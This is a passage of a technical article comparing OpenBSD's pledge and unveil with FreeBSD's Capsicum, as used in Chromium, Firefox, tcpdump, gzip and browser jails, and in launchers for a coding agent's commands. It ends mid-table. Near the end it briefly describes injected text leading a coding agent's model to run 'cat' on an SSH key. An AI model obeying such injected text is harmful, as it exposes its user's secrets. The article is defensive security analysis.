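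Chromium's loss of access to files outside the unveiled paths is more predictable. A web developer who keeps her site in `/var/www/htdocs` can't open its pages directly in Chromium until she or her administrator adds the directory to `unveil.main`. After each update, one of them has to merge that edit with any changes in the port's sample files.

Cameras stopped working too. OpenBSD's *unbreak video(4) support by using the proper type for ioctl(2)'s request argument* restored them by correcting a type, adding a promise to the main process and unveiling `/dev/video`. A feature that uses a new kind of device may need changes to both the pledge promises and the unveiled paths.

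The port has two switches for turning off the restrictions, both meant only for debugging. `--disable-unveil`, which the patches (FreeBSD, 2025) add to Chromium, leaves the pledges in place, but the renderer's `rpath` promise then lets it read any file the user can. A hijacked renderer could read an SSH key and send it out in an ordinary web request.

The README describes `--no-sandbox` as the switch for turning off pledge. In the 2025 source, it also turns off unveil, because the function returns before calling either one. A user who tries `--no-sandbox` to find out whether a pledge is breaking an extension therefore runs Chromium without either protection.

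### Firefox's sandbox in Mozilla's own source

Mozilla accepted OpenBSD's sandbox into Firefox. Landry Breuil, writing as gaston in *Implement sandboxing on OpenBSD with pledge()*, added pledge in Firefox 63, and stein's work on unveil followed in Firefox 72. By contrast, the Chromium sandbox is still a patch in the July 2025 source. The patch adds a new file and makes smaller changes elsewhere, and the port's maintainers have to keep all of it working as Chromium changes.

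Breuil's first problem was that Firefox used operations that no promise covered. One was `shmget`, which creates memory that several processes can share. Firefox used it to draw its windows. OpenBSD had little reason to add a promise for `shmget`, because no program in the base system would have benefited. Breuil disabled the Firefox code that used it on OpenBSD. He said graphics were then "terrible on most chipsets" unless Firefox used hardware acceleration. He also disabled code that looked up information about Firefox's own process.

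The camera posed a different problem because Firefox opened it only when a website requested it, long after the pledge, and no promise covered video devices at the time. Opening the camera before the pledge would have worked technically, but Breuil saw no justification for opening a camera that the user might never need. Opening files before entering a sandbox works only when the files a program will need can be identified in advance.

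When a user opened a downloaded file, Firefox's "Open With" menu was missing most programs, including PDF viewers, because unveil had hidden them from Firefox. Stein worked around this by having Firefox run `xdg-open`, a small program that opens a file in the user's default application. This works because `xdg-open` runs outside both pledge and unveil, but it also gives an attacker who controls Firefox's main process a way to start an unrestricted program.

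Mozilla's engineers found problems that a port's maintainers might have missed. Stein's third draft let the content process, Firefox's equivalent of a renderer, read and write the user's `~/Downloads` folder. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, reviewing the draft, called this "seriously wrong", and Stein made the access read-only. Pascutto also asked whether the content process still needed `inet`. Stein had been running without it for days and noticed no problems. Breuil, who had included `inet` in his first version, said he had "absolutely zero memory why". Another developer suggested it might be for displaying windows over a network.

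Jed Davis pointed out a problem with using `unveil` in a program with several threads. If another thread opens a file between the first and last `unveil` calls, the kernel may refuse access even though a later call would allow it. A program can avoid this by unveiling its paths before it starts any threads, but it may then have to unveil more paths, to cover files that it would otherwise have opened before calling `unveil`. Chromium's sandbox code assumes that only one thread is running when it starts.

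The developers also disagreed about where to keep the path lists. Stein's first version used files in `/etc/firefox`, following the Chromium port. Breuil objected that this location "feels deeply wrong to me", and Mozilla's engineers were reluctant to create a system-wide settings file. Stein moved the lists into Firefox's preferences, but later versions returned them to `/etc/firefox`. A line reading `disable` at the top of one of these files turns off the corresponding call, so an administrator can turn off the sandbox without a command-line option.

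Firefox's sandbox was no tighter than Chromium's, despite Mozilla's review. Firefox 63's content process had every promise that Chromium's renderer had in 2025 except `flock`, plus `wpath`, `cpath`, `inet`, `unix` and `drm`. Stein's third unveil draft also let the content process read and write `~/.mozilla`, where Firefox keeps cookies and saved passwords, while Chromium's renderer can access only `/dev/null`.

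Both browsers also need continuing work as their developers add processes. Firefox's separate process for decoding media was disabled on OpenBSD. To enable it in Firefox 91, gaston first had to work out which promises and files it needed (*enable RDD process on OpenBSD, sandbox it with pledge/unveil*). Firefox can log its pledge and unveil calls at startup, which helps with this, but isopenbsdsecu.re describes pledge failures as hard to debug, with the system-call tracer `ktrace` as the developer's "sole friend".

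## How FreeBSD's Capsicum works

A program under Capsicum enters capability mode by calling `cap_enter`, and from then on its access depends on its descriptors. It therefore doesn't need the lists of operations and paths that a Chromium renderer needs on OpenBSD. Capsicum first appeared as an experiment in FreeBSD 9.0 and has been part of the standard kernel since 10.0, according to the University of Cambridge's *Capsicum for FreeBSD*.

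### What cap_enter takes away

`cap_enter` takes no arguments. It sets a flag on the process, and from then on the kernel refuses requests that identify their target by a global name, meaning one that any process on the machine could use. Watson and colleagues listed eleven families of such names in FreeBSD, including file paths, process IDs, internet addresses, the names of shared memory segments, and the names of system settings accessed through `sysctl`.

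A process in capability mode therefore can't open `/etc/passwd`, connect to a server by its address or signal another process by its ID. It can still read and write its open descriptors and accept connections on a socket that was already listening. A few calls work in a reduced form. For example, `shm_open` can create only unnamed shared memory, and `sysctl` can access about 60 of more than 15,000 settings, according to FreeBSD's January 2026 manual.

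The most useful of these reduced calls is `openat`, which opens a file relative to a directory the process already has open. In capability mode, it can open only files beneath that directory. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, a process can use it to open `libc.so.7`, but not `../etc/passwd` or `/etc/passwd`. The 2010 design refused every path containing `..`, even if the path stayed inside the directory. Its designers feared that two cooperating sandboxes could keep rearranging directories while the kernel followed a path, until one escaped.

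The kernel applies this rule during the lookup itself, in `namei`, the function that resolves all paths. This avoids the weakness of systrace and similar tools, which left a gap between checking a path and using it. Watson and colleagues explain that the check also covers a path lookup in `fexecve` that a filter on system calls would miss. `fexecve` runs a program from a descriptor instead of a path, but the kernel must also open the program's run-time linker, the code that loads its libraries, using a path stored in the program's file.

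### The log reader under Capsicum

The log reader from the section on pledge and unveil would look like this on FreeBSD:

```c
#include <sys/capsicum.h>
#include <err.h>
#include <fcntl.h>

int
main(void)
{
	cap_rights_t r;
	int conf, logs;

	conf = open("/etc/logview.conf", O_RDONLY);
	logs = open("/var/log/app", O_RDONLY | O_DIRECTORY);
	if (conf == -1 || logs == -1)
		err(1, "open");

	cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_READ);
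	if (cap_rights_limit(conf, &r) == -1)
		err(1, "conf");
	cap_rights_init(&r, CAP_READ, CAP_LOOKUP);
	if (cap_rights_limit(logs, &r) == -1)
		err(1, "logs");
	if (cap_enter() == -1)
		err(1, "cap_enter");

	/* parse conf, then open and print the logs it names */
	return 0;
}
```

Each line below shows what one further call would do after `cap_enter`:

| Later call | Result |
|---|---|
| `read(conf, buf, n)` | Works |
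| `fchmod(conf, 0644)` | Fails with ENOTCAPABLE: no `CAP_FCHMOD` |
| `open("/etc/logview.conf", O_RDONLY)` | Fails with ECAPMODE |
| `openat(logs, "today.log", O_RDONLY)` | Works |
| `openat(logs, "today.log", O_WRONLY)` | Fails with ENOTCAPABLE: no `CAP_WRITE` |
| `openat(logs, "../other/x.log", O_RDONLY)` | Fails: the path leaves the directory |
| `socket(AF_INET, SOCK_STREAM, 0)` | Works, but a `connect` on the new socket fails |
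| `kill(4120, SIGTERM)` | Fails with ECAPMODE |
| `execl("/bin/sh", "sh", NULL)` | Fails with ECAPMODE |

Creating a socket is harmless because the socket has no address yet. If the process tries to connect the socket to an address, the kernel denies the request.

FreeBSD's kernel doesn't kill the reader for any of these calls, whereas OpenBSD's would for some of them. A hijacked process can therefore keep testing what it is allowed to do, much as it can under pledge's `error` promise. An administrator can change a setting so that every violation also sends the process a SIGTRAP signal (FreeBSD, *cap_enter.2*).

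On OpenBSD, the reader could keep calling `open` with the full paths of its logs, but under Capsicum it has to call `openat` with the `logs` descriptor. Any library that calls `open` for the program has the same problem.

### Rights on a descriptor

`cap_enter` controls what a process can reach, and `cap_rights_limit` controls what it can do with those things. Each right corresponds to a kind of operation on a descriptor. `CAP_READ` and `CAP_WRITE` cover reading and writing, `CAP_FSTAT` covers looking up a file's details, `CAP_MMAP` covers mapping it into memory, and `CAP_LOOKUP` lets a directory serve as the starting point for `openat`. Watson and colleagues settled on roughly 60 rights, aiming for a middle ground between older capability systems, which had only send and receive rights, and frameworks such as SELinux, which have hundreds of checks.

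According to FreeBSD's *cap_rights_limit.2*, a new descriptor created through `openat` or by accepting a connection inherits the rights of the descriptor it came from. The log reader's directory descriptor lacks `CAP_WRITE`, so any log the reader opens through it will also lack that right.

Some system calls are too broad for a single right. `ioctl` is a catch-all for device-specific commands, and a process with permission to use it on a disk could do almost anything the disk's driver offers. Capsicum therefore has a separate call, `cap_ioctls_limit`, that lists the permitted commands. The storage daemon `hastd` uses it to limit its worker process, which can read, write and lock its disk, to two device commands, one to delete blocks and one to flush them.

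A process can send a descriptor to another process over a local socket, and the descriptor's rights go with it. A program that has a file open for reading and writing can give a less trusted helper read-only access by duplicating the descriptor, limiting the copy to `CAP_READ` and sending the copy. Anderson points out that a process on ordinary Unix can't turn a read-write descriptor into a read-only one.

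### Starting other processes

A process in capability mode can still fork, and the child inherits that mode along with its parent's descriptors and their rights. A parent normally manages its child through the child's process number, which is a global name, so FreeBSD provides `pdfork`, which returns a descriptor for the child instead. The parent can use this descriptor to signal the child or wait for it to exit. If the parent closes the descriptor or crashes, the kernel terminates the child.

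Executing another program is harder. `execve` fails because it takes a path. `fexecve` takes a descriptor, but an ordinary program still needs its linker and libraries. The 2010 prototype ran a modified linker directly and gave it descriptors for the library directories. Capability mode and the rights on descriptors both survive execution, so Capsicum avoids the doubt about whether OpenBSD's unveiled paths do. A setuid program started this way doesn't gain its owner's powers. Most software expects to open files by path, so it needs changes or outside help to run in capability mode.

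`cap_enter` leaves the memory of the calling process unchanged. If the process has already read a password, an attacker who later takes it over can find the password there. A new program starts with clean memory, and FreeBSD's *CAP_ENTER(2)* (2023) therefore advises using `fexecve` to give sandboxed code an environment with as few inherited rights as possible.

### Casper

Many programs need something new after they have entered the sandbox. A network tool that prints host names, for example, has to look them up as they appear. Casper is a set of helper services that do such work from outside the sandbox. Freeland shows the sequence for network access:

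```c
cap_channel_t *casper, *net;

casper = cap_init();
net = cap_service_open(casper, "system.net");
cap_close(casper);
cap_enter();

cap_getaddrinfo(net, "freebsd.org", "80", NULL, &res);
```

The program first connects to Casper and opens a channel to the network service. It then closes the Casper connection so that it can't open channels to other services later. After `cap_enter`, it calls `cap_getaddrinfo` instead of `getaddrinfo`. The call sends a message to the helper, which does the lookup with its own access and returns the answer. Similarly, `cap_connect` sends the helper an unconnected socket, which the helper connects and returns.

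Casper's early services could supply random numbers, read system settings, and look up host names, users, and groups. Current services can also open files that the user names on the command line.

A program that opens a channel to a Casper service gets everything the service offers, so Freeland admits that these services are "kind of like privilege silos". Most services therefore let the program set limits before it handles untrusted data. In his example, the network service may resolve only `freebsd.org`, on port 80, and do nothing else.

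### tcpdump

`tcpdump` captures packets from a network and prints them as text. Its parsers interpret data from anyone who can send a packet, and they have a long history of security bugs. The program suits Capsicum because it gathers what it needs at the start. It translates the user's filter into a form the kernel can run, opens the packet-capture device `/dev/bpf`, and then reads and prints packets in a loop. Watson and colleagues sandboxed it by adding two lines just before the loop, which call `cap_enter` and check for failure.

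They then listed its remaining descriptors and found that it still had full use of the user's terminal, including reading key presses. A few more lines of code limited standard input to `CAP_FSTAT`, which permits only reading metadata, and the two output descriptors to writing, seeking and reading metadata.

Suppose an attacker sends a packet that exploits a parser and takes over this version of `tcpdump`. The attacker can see every packet the program captures, which may include unencrypted passwords, and can mislead the user with false output. But the attacker cannot open the user's SSH key, start a shell or connect to a server.

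An attacker could probably still have sent captured data out over the network in the 2010 version, though Watson and colleagues don't discuss this. Their listing shows `/dev/bpf` open for both reading and writing, with no limit on its rights, and a program that writes to that device puts a packet on the network. Removing `CAP_WRITE` would have prevented this. FreeBSD did the equivalent in `dhclient`, which obtains a machine's network address. Its unprivileged process can now only read from `/dev/bpf`.

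The two-line change also broke the lookups that `tcpdump` uses to print host names. The C library didn't read its name-server settings until the first lookup, and by then `tcpdump` could no longer open the file. Watson and colleagues got around this by sending lookups to a local daemon. They saw the problem as a general one, because libraries often delay setup until it is needed, and a programmer may not know everywhere this happens.

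For a time, `tcpdump` on FreeBSD ran in the sandbox only with `-n`, which prints numeric addresses and so avoids DNS lookups. Casper's DNS service removed that condition, but an attacker who hijacks the parser might now be able to send data out by hiding it in lookups. The DNS service needs tight limits for the same reason that Freeland's network service does.

### Privilege silos

Freeland illustrates his argument about pledge's "privilege silos" with a daemon that passes messages from ordinary programs to a device. The daemon has to signal those programs and sometimes write to shared memory that they name. To send a signal under pledge, it must promise `proc`, which also lets it fork and change priorities. Freeland finds no promise that covers the shared memory. (He also lists `unix` as the promise for using the device, which looks like a slip, since `unix` covers local sockets.) Under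 Capsicum, the daemon opens the device and its socket in advance, and a Casper helper, which the developer would have to write, sends the signals and writes to the shared memory.

The argument is easier to judge on a program that needs to read one file. The table shows which files an attacker could read after taking over such a program, leaving aside the few system files that OpenBSD always exposes:

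| How the program uses the file | pledge alone | pledge with unveil | Capsicum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens it once, at the start | That file | That file | That file |
| Reopens it after another program has replaced it | Every file the user can read | That file | Everything in its directory, unless a helper opens the file |
| Finds its name later, in a known folder | Every file the user can read | That folder | That folder |

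Freeland is right about pledge alone, because a program that opens files after calling pledge needs `rpath`. But his comparison leaves out unveil, which OpenBSD shipped seven years before his talk. With unveil, there is no difference in two of the cases. In the other, OpenBSD's limit is tighter, because a Capsicum descriptor still refers to the old file.

The argument is stronger in other cases. Unveil restricts only paths, so a program that has to open network connections late in its run still needs pledge's `inet` promise, which covers every address and port. A Casper service can limit the program to chosen hosts. Unveil's flags are also coarser than Capsicum's rights. FreeBSD's `auditdistd` copies security logs between machines, and its receiving process can add records to a log but can't read or change existing ones. Unveil's `w` flag doesn't distinguish adding to a file from overwriting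 it.

### The cost of rewriting

OpenBSD's defenders can also reply that pledge takes much less work than Capsicum. The compression tool `gzip`, for example, opens files one after another as it runs, so it can't simply open everything first and then call `cap_enter`. Watson and colleagues split it into two processes. One opens each pair of input and output files, and the other, which is sandboxed, receives their descriptors and does the compression. The split added 409 lines, about 16 percent of the program, and 2.37 milliseconds to each run.

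When Watson and colleagues sandboxed `gzip`, their first version was unexpectedly faster than the original. It was using the wrong algorithm because the variable that stored the user's chosen compression level never reached the sandboxed process. The compiler didn't detect the mistake because the variable existed in both processes. Watson and colleagues call programmability the largest problem with Capsicum and with other methods that split a program into processes.

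Adding pledge to `gzip` would take only a few lines and wouldn't require splitting the program into separate processes. But the code that decompresses a hostile file would then run in the same process that opens files, with access to whatever paths the user might want to compress. The Capsicum version protects against this, but a developer has to be willing to write the extra code.

Some conversions are much simpler. Anderson shows that `bhyve`, the FreeBSD program that runs virtual machines, needed only minimal changes. For harder conversions, FreeBSD's tracing tool `ktrace` can record what Capsicum would refuse. In Freeland's example, the program never enters capability mode, so it keeps running while `ktrace` collects a list of things to fix.

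### Capsicum in FreeBSD's own programs

Fewer programs use Capsicum than pledge because it takes more effort to adopt. The University of Cambridge's list of programs that use Capsicum, which dates from FreeBSD 10 and 11, has 13 entries, and `bhyve` has adopted it since. On OpenBSD, almost every program in the base system used pledge by 2019. The FreeBSD number is probably higher now, but nothing suggests that it is close to OpenBSD's.

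FreeBSD programs that use Capsicum get precise limits. `dhclient` can overwrite its file of network leases but not read it. `uefisign`, which signs software for a computer's secure startup, uses a process with no access to the private key to parse the files it is signing. `rwhod`, which collects reports of who is logged in to other machines, receives them in a process that can only write, and only to one directory. Even `uniq`, which removes repeated lines from text, runs in capability mode.

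### The 2024 audit

Capsicum's guarantees depend on the kernel code that a sandboxed process can still reach. In June and July 2024 the security firm Synacktiv examined that code for 40 person-days, and spent 20 more on `bhyve`. Pronchery, Sowerby and colleagues (2024), in *Security Audit of the Capsicum and bhyve Subsystems*, describe Capsicum as generally well written and mature. Synacktiv nevertheless found five problems on that side of the audit:

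| Where | Severity | Fixed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code for locks that processes share | Critical | 4 September |
| Message library that Casper uses: size calculations | High | 4 September |
| Message library that Casper uses: reading lists of strings | Medium | 4 September |
| Kernel code for access control lists | Low | 9 August |
| Kernel code for pipes | Remark | 8 August |

The critical flaw was that the kernel could miscount how many users a piece of its memory had. If several threads released a shared lock at the same moment, the kernel could free the memory while something was still using it. A sandboxed process could exploit this to corrupt the kernel and escape the sandbox. Even a program that had set all its limits correctly was exposed, because the bug did not involve paths or rights.

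The high-severity flaw affected programs that use Casper. A sandboxed process could send a helper a message with false sizes, overflow its memory and possibly take over the helper. Because the helper runs outside the caller's sandbox to have more access, Pronchery and colleagues class this as a sandbox escape too. Each service that makes Capsicum more practical is also another program an attacker can target. FreeBSD had to issue a second fix for the library two weeks after the first.

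The other 22 findings concerned `bhyve`. Capsicum limits what an attacker can do after breaking out of a virtual machine into the `bhyve` process, but one of the critical bugs let an attacker break directly into the kernel, where Capsicum's limits don't apply.

FreeBSD 15.0 followed in December 2025 and seems not to have changed Capsicum's design. FreeBSD's status report for that quarter mentions Capsicum only in connection with the audit. The 15.1 manual still describes capability mode, descriptor rights and process descriptors as before, with Casper as a separate library. Its page on `cap_enter` dates from March 2023.

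## Chromium and Capsicum on FreeBSD

Capsicum's designers used it to sandbox Chromium in 2010, and people still cite the browser as an example of Capsicum in use. But the work stayed a research prototype, and the FreeBSD port of Chromium that users install appears never to have adopted it. An attacker who takes over a renderer on FreeBSD can therefore read the user's SSH key and send it to a server, which OpenBSD's port prevents.

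### The 2010 prototype

Chromium on FreeBSD had no sandbox when Watson and colleagues put its renderers into capability mode. They left the main browser process with the user's full access. The change needed little new code because Chromium's developers had already prepared the renderers for sandboxes on other systems. For example, a renderer could already receive its fonts as open file descriptors instead of looking for the files itself.

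The largest change was to shared memory, which renderers use to deliver finished pages to the main process. The Linux version used System V shared memory, where a process finds a block of memory by a number that any other process can use. Capability mode forbids global names of this kind, so Watson and colleagues switched to code from the Mac version, which uses descriptors. To Chromium's roughly 4.3 million lines, they added about 100 to call `cap_enter` and limit the descriptors that renderers held, such as those for fonts and Chromium's data files.

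They then compared the result with the five other sandboxes that Chromium used at the time:

| System | Method | Lines of code | Main weakness they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access control lists | 22,350 | Leaves network connections and many USB sticks unprotected |
| Linux | `chroot` | 605 | Leaves the network open and needs a helper with superuser rights |
| Linux | SELinux | 200 | Gives all renderers the same broad rights, including reading all of `/etc` |
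| Linux | seccomp | 11,301 | Lets a renderer read any file the user can |
| Mac OS X | Seatbelt | 560 | Grants broad rights, in a policy kept apart from the code |
| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 | Leaves no separate policy for tools to analyse |

The low Capsicum figure understates the work involved. It leaves out the kernel changes, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion depended on sandbox support that Chromium already had. Most of the Windows code forwards system calls to a trusted process, while the FreeBSD version could largely rely on existing code for this. The SELinux figure is also uncertain, since Anderson's 2017 comparison puts Chromium's policy at thousands of lines. The table is stronger evidence that Capsicum was easy to add to Chromium than that a Capsicum sandbox takes a two-hundredth of the work of a Windows one.

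Capsicum also couldn't fix the way Chromium divided websites among its renderers. Watson and colleagues noted that Chromium didn't consistently give each site its own sandbox. An attacker who hijacked a renderer might therefore have seen another site's data, even though the user's files were out of reach.

### What the prototype left unfinished

The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Chromium-Capsicum README* calls the software a research prototype and advises caution. Its list of remaining work includes two problems with descriptors.

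Chromium creates renderers by copying a process it keeps ready, called the zygote. The prototype didn't close all the descriptors that a renderer inherited from the zygote. If the zygote had a log file open for writing, for example, a hijacked renderer could have written to it even in capability mode.

Renderers also had more rights than necessary on some descriptors they did need. The README lists limiting those rights as future work, apart from those on the data files, which were already limited. The version it describes seems less complete than the one in the 2010 paper, but the README has no date, so it isn't clear which came first.

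The prototype also turned off the shared memory that Chromium normally used to send images to X11, the system that displays windows. X11 supported only System V shared memory, so the developers considered copying each image from one kind to the other. In the longer term, they wanted to change X11.

According to the FreeBSD Wiki's *Chromium + Capsicum*, users who wanted to try the prototype had to install FreeBSD 8.0, replace its kernel and base system with experimental versions, and build a modified Chromium. FreshPorts' *chromium* dates the ordinary port to October 2010, more than three years before Capsicum became part of the standard kernel. During that time, a port that depended on `cap_enter` wouldn't have worked on most users' machines.

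### Two chances to adopt it

By 2016 the kernel was no longer an obstacle. When a user asked how much of Chromium's sandboxing worked on FreeBSD, the FreeBSD developer Daroussin replied that neither Chromium's developers nor FreeBSD had ever integrated the Capsicum patches (*Chromium sandboxing on FreeBSD*, 2016). Google had sponsored the Capsicum work, but he said Chromium's developers almost never accepted patches for FreeBSD, so the port needed 395 patches of its own. Daroussin had worked on the port himself but had since stopped.

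The next attempt came in January 2023, after FreeBSD's port had switched to the patches it shares with OpenBSD. A user called sigsys (2023), in *[Bug 269234] www/chromium*, proposed "basic Capsicum support for renderer processes". The patch also cleaned up FreeBSD's sandbox code, parts of which still used OpenBSD's header files.

The proposal put renderers into capability mode and limited their standard input, output and error descriptors to protect the user's terminal, as in `tcpdump`. All other descriptors kept their full rights. sigsys didn't know what other descriptors a renderer might receive or how dangerous the device commands on them could be. But sigsys reported that the patch had worked without problems so far and "should be better than nothing".

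That was a fair assessment. Even without limits on the other descriptors, a hijacked renderer couldn't have opened an SSH key or connected to a server by its address. If it held a descriptor for a graphics device, it might have been able to send unexpected commands to the device and so attack the device's driver in the kernel.

A week later sigsys extended the patch to some of Chromium's utility processes, and six days after that updated it for Chromium 110. By then the bug had received two comments, both from sigsys. FreeBSD's later source code has no trace of the proposed sandbox.

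### What FreeBSD's code does now

FreeBSD's port of Iridium, a browser based on Chromium, contains a copy of the sandbox code from September 2025. FreeBSD's port of Electron 37, which developers use to build desktop applications with Chromium, contains an almost identical copy from February 2025. Neither copy calls `cap_enter` or limits the rights on any descriptor.

Much of the FreeBSD code prepares for a sandbox in the same way as OpenBSD's version, but the sandbox never starts. The code still includes a comment that setting up the user's certificate store "won't work after unveil(2)", although the FreeBSD version doesn't call unveil.

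The code then limits how much memory each process except the main one can use for data. If it can't set this limit, the process stops. Otherwise the function runs any additional setup code it received and reports success. The memory limit may defeat an exploit that needs very large allocations, but it doesn't restrict access to files, network connections or other programs.

An older FreeBSD version did even less. Its startup function only logged the process type, and the `IsSandboxed` function always returned false.

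The 2025 files come from related ports, but Chromium's own port uses the same shared patches, so it probably has the same code. According to FreshPorts, Chromium's port had reached version 154 by September 2026. It could have gained a sandbox after the 2025 files, but there is no sign of one.

In March 2026, brynet, an OpenBSD developer, made the latest public correction in vermaden's *FreeBSD Capsicum vs. Linux Seccomp Process Sandboxing*, a Hacker News discussion of an article that used Chromium as its main example of Capsicum. He wrote that the Capsicum work had never entered the official port and that "not a single browser on FreeBSD uses Capsicum or any form of sandboxing". He works on a competing system, but Daroussin, from the FreeBSD side, had said much the same about the patches, and the source code supports both accounts.

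*Capsicum vs seccomp*, by Voss, has changed since daily.dev summarized it. The summary describes a comparison of Chromium's renderers on FreeBSD and Linux, but the current version compares `tcpdump` instead.

### The attempt on Firefox

Firefox's Capsicum sandbox didn't get past a prototype either. *Implement sandboxing on FreeBSD with Capsicum*, a bug report by val from around the time of Firefox 74, described putting Firefox's content process into capability mode.

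The difficulty was that Firefox and its libraries open files by path. To avoid rewriting all that code, val wrote a small library that the system loads before the others and that replaces standard functions such as `open`. If the content process asks for `/usr/share/fonts/a.ttf`, for example, the replacement function finds a directory descriptor that Firefox opened before entering the sandbox, perhaps for `/usr/share/fonts`, and uses `openat` to open `a.ttf` beneath it.

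This worked surprisingly well. Pages could play sound and use the graphics card for 3D images. But val found a strange failure in web connections and traced it to NSS, Firefox's cryptography library. NSS loads some of its own parts by path and reads random numbers from `/dev/urandom`, and the sandbox blocked both. The same fault affected the encryption functions Firefox offers to web pages.

val got NSS working by intercepting more calls, but other problems followed. A sound library tried to start the system's audio server from inside the sandbox, and an update to Firefox's code broke the way the process found its own files. Eventually val concluded that intercepting library functions "kinda sucks", and that FreeBSD should first let sandboxed programs use ordinary paths within a restricted part of the file system. The bug remains open, with nobody assigned to it.

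### Documented obstacles and guesses

The best-documented obstacle is the work of maintaining code outside Chromium's main source. Daroussin's complaint is one side of a dispute, and Google may have had good reasons for refusing the patches, but the 395 patches are evidence of that work either way. Chromium also changes quickly, which is why sigsys had to update a two-week-old patch. The February 2026 mailing-list archive (FreeBSD, 2026) lists reports that a new dependency had broken the port's build and that recent versions didn't compile on 64-bit ARM processors. Fixing such failures leaves maintainers less time for a sandbox that most users will never notice.

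But these obstacles don't fully explain the outcome. OpenBSD's maintainers also have to maintain their sandbox as a patch, and FreeBSD now shares most of the work of porting Chromium with them. FreeBSD's build even calls the startup function where a sandbox would begin.

The evidence suggests that Capsicum's design is not the obstacle for Chromium's renderers, despite the trouble with Firefox. The prototype needed few changes, and sigsys had a simpler version running in 2023. On OpenBSD, a renderer works with only `/dev/null` visible, so it evidently doesn't need to open other files by path. It might still need some changes for capability mode, which returns different errors and blocks more than file access.

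The design probably matters more for the main process, which has to open any file the user chooses and save downloads wherever the user wants. Under Capsicum, a helper outside the sandbox would have to open those files. None of these attempts put the main process into capability mode, so nobody knows how much work that would take.

brynet offers another explanation for Capsicum's limited use, which is that FreeBSD lacks OpenBSD's decades of work on splitting programs into processes with different access. That may be true of FreeBSD's own utilities, but it doesn't fit Chromium, whose developers had already split it. A more likely explanation is that the port never had a maintainer willing to take on the sandbox and keep it working, though that is also a guess.

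### Browsers in jails

FreeBSD users can instead restrict a browser from outside with a jail. A jail gives a group of processes its own directory tree and limits their view of the rest of the machine. It doesn't require any changes to the browser's code.

*Running Web Browsers in FreeBSD Jail* describes how a user who missed OpenBSD's browser restrictions set up a jail on FreeBSD 14.1. He installed a second copy of FreeBSD's base system in the jail, along with Firefox, LibreWolf and Iridium. Using OpenBSD's `unveil.main` file as a guide, he then gave the browsers access to selected host directories, which didn't include his SSH keys.

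Making the browsers usable meant opening several more holes:

| What the jail shares with the host | Why |
|---|---|
| `/tmp`, for reading and writing | To reach the X11 display |
| `/var/run/user`, for reading and writing | To stop errors from desktop services |
| Graphics and sound devices | To draw pages and play sound |
| `~/Downloads`, for reading and writing | To save files |
| Browser profiles, for reading and writing | To keep settings and logins |
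| Fonts, icons and themes, for reading | To match the rest of the desktop |

With these in place, websites and high-resolution video worked normally.

The jail would keep a hijacked renderer from reading the SSH keys, but it would protect little else. All three browsers share one jail, and the jail doesn't separate a renderer from the main process, so the attacker could read every browser's saved passwords and cookies and send them out. The renderer could also reach the X11 display, where a program can usually record what the user types in other windows, so the attacker could capture a password she typed into a terminal outside the jail.

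This setup also creates a new risk on the host. Only the superuser can start a program in the jail, so the author lets his ordinary account run a launch script as the superuser without a password. The script is in his own `~/.local/bin` folder, so any program running under his account outside the jail could replace it with its own script and gain full control of the machine. Keeping the script in a directory that only the superuser can change would fix this.

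## Restricting programs that were not written for it

Coding agents mostly run programs that somebody else wrote, such as `cat`, compilers, test suites and installer scripts. Outside OpenBSD, few of these restrict themselves. A harness can call `cap_enter` itself just before it launches a program with `exec`, since it can't add the call to a compiled program. Most commands started this way under Capsicum fail before any of their own code runs, whereas most work under Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism.

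### `cat` in capability mode

Suppose a launcher on FreeBSD enters capability mode and then tries to run `cat /home/ana/notes/today.txt`. Anderson, Godfrey and Watson (2017), in *Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum*, describe four obstacles and a way around each:

| Step | Why it fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The launcher executes `/bin/cat` | `execve` takes a path | Open the file beforehand and call `fexecve` |
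| The kernel looks for the run-time linker | The program's file gives the linker's location as a path | Execute the linker itself and give it `cat`'s descriptor |
| The linker looks for the C library | It searches `/lib` by path | Give the linker descriptors for the library directories |
| `cat` opens the note | It calls `open` with a path | Load a library that replaces `open` |

The second and third obstacles arise because `cat`, like nearly all modern programs, is dynamically linked, so the linker has to load shared libraries before `cat`'s own code begins. When a program calls `cap_enter` itself, its libraries are already loaded.

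The 2010 Capsicum prototype needed a modified linker for this. Anderson and colleagues describe equivalent changes to FreeBSD's standard linker, which they expected in release 12.0. The linker's `-f` option takes the descriptor of the program to run, and the environment variable `LD_LIBRARY_PATH_FDS` lists descriptors for the library directories. Open descriptors and environment variables survive `exec`, so the launcher can prepare them in advance.

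### Translating paths into descriptors

`cat` now starts, but it still can't open the note. Anderson and colleagues solve this with a library called libpreopen, which turns paths into descriptors much as val's library for Firefox did. The launcher opens the directories that the command may use and lists their names and descriptors in shared memory. It also sets the environment variable `LD_PRELOAD` so that the linker loads libpreopen before the C library.

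The kernel still enforces the sandbox, so a hostile program gains nothing by bypassing libpreopen with direct system calls. But harmless programs that bypass the C library can't open their files either. kandi's *capsicumizer* describes a launcher with this limitation. The launcher applies profiles like AppArmor's and can run some graphical programs, such as the text editor gedit, but anything built with the standard Go compiler can't open files, even in directories that the profile allows. GitHub's and Docker's command-line tools are Go programs, so this limitation would soon affect a coding agent.

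Anderson and colleagues built a launcher, capsh, as a proof of concept. It ran one program at a time and supported only simple programs whose needs it could list in advance. It had advanced little when Gupta, in the FreeBSD Wiki's *Oblivious Sandboxing with Capsicum*, proposed extending it to the `file` utility and the Clang compiler. An early milestone in the proposal was to run `cat` safely.

A launcher also has to decide which files to open for the program. Anderson and colleagues suggest taking hints from the command line, because a user who types a file's name probably wants the program to open it. This works less well for a coding agent, where the model writes the command line. If injected text led the model to write `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, a launcher that followed the hint would open the key and pass it to `cat`.

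### Leash

libpreopen handles files, but many commands also need to connect to servers and start other programs. Soleimani Jadidi and Anderson, in *Leash*, add a supervisor process that stays outside the sandbox. A preloaded library intercepts calls that capability mode forbids. It replaces some with safe versions and sends the rest to the supervisor, which checks a policy file and may act on the program's behalf.

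The policy lists paths, network addresses and system settings, with the access the program may have to each. It also sets a default for anything not listed. The supervisor can allow a request, refuse it, kill the program or ask the user.

Soleimani Jadidi and Anderson tested Leash on the installer for Ruby Version Manager, a shell script that users download and run. The script resembles a coding agent in that it starts many other programs, all of which have to run in the sandbox. With Leash, the installer took 6.25 seconds instead of 5.68, or 10 percent longer.

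| Program | Intercepted calls | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
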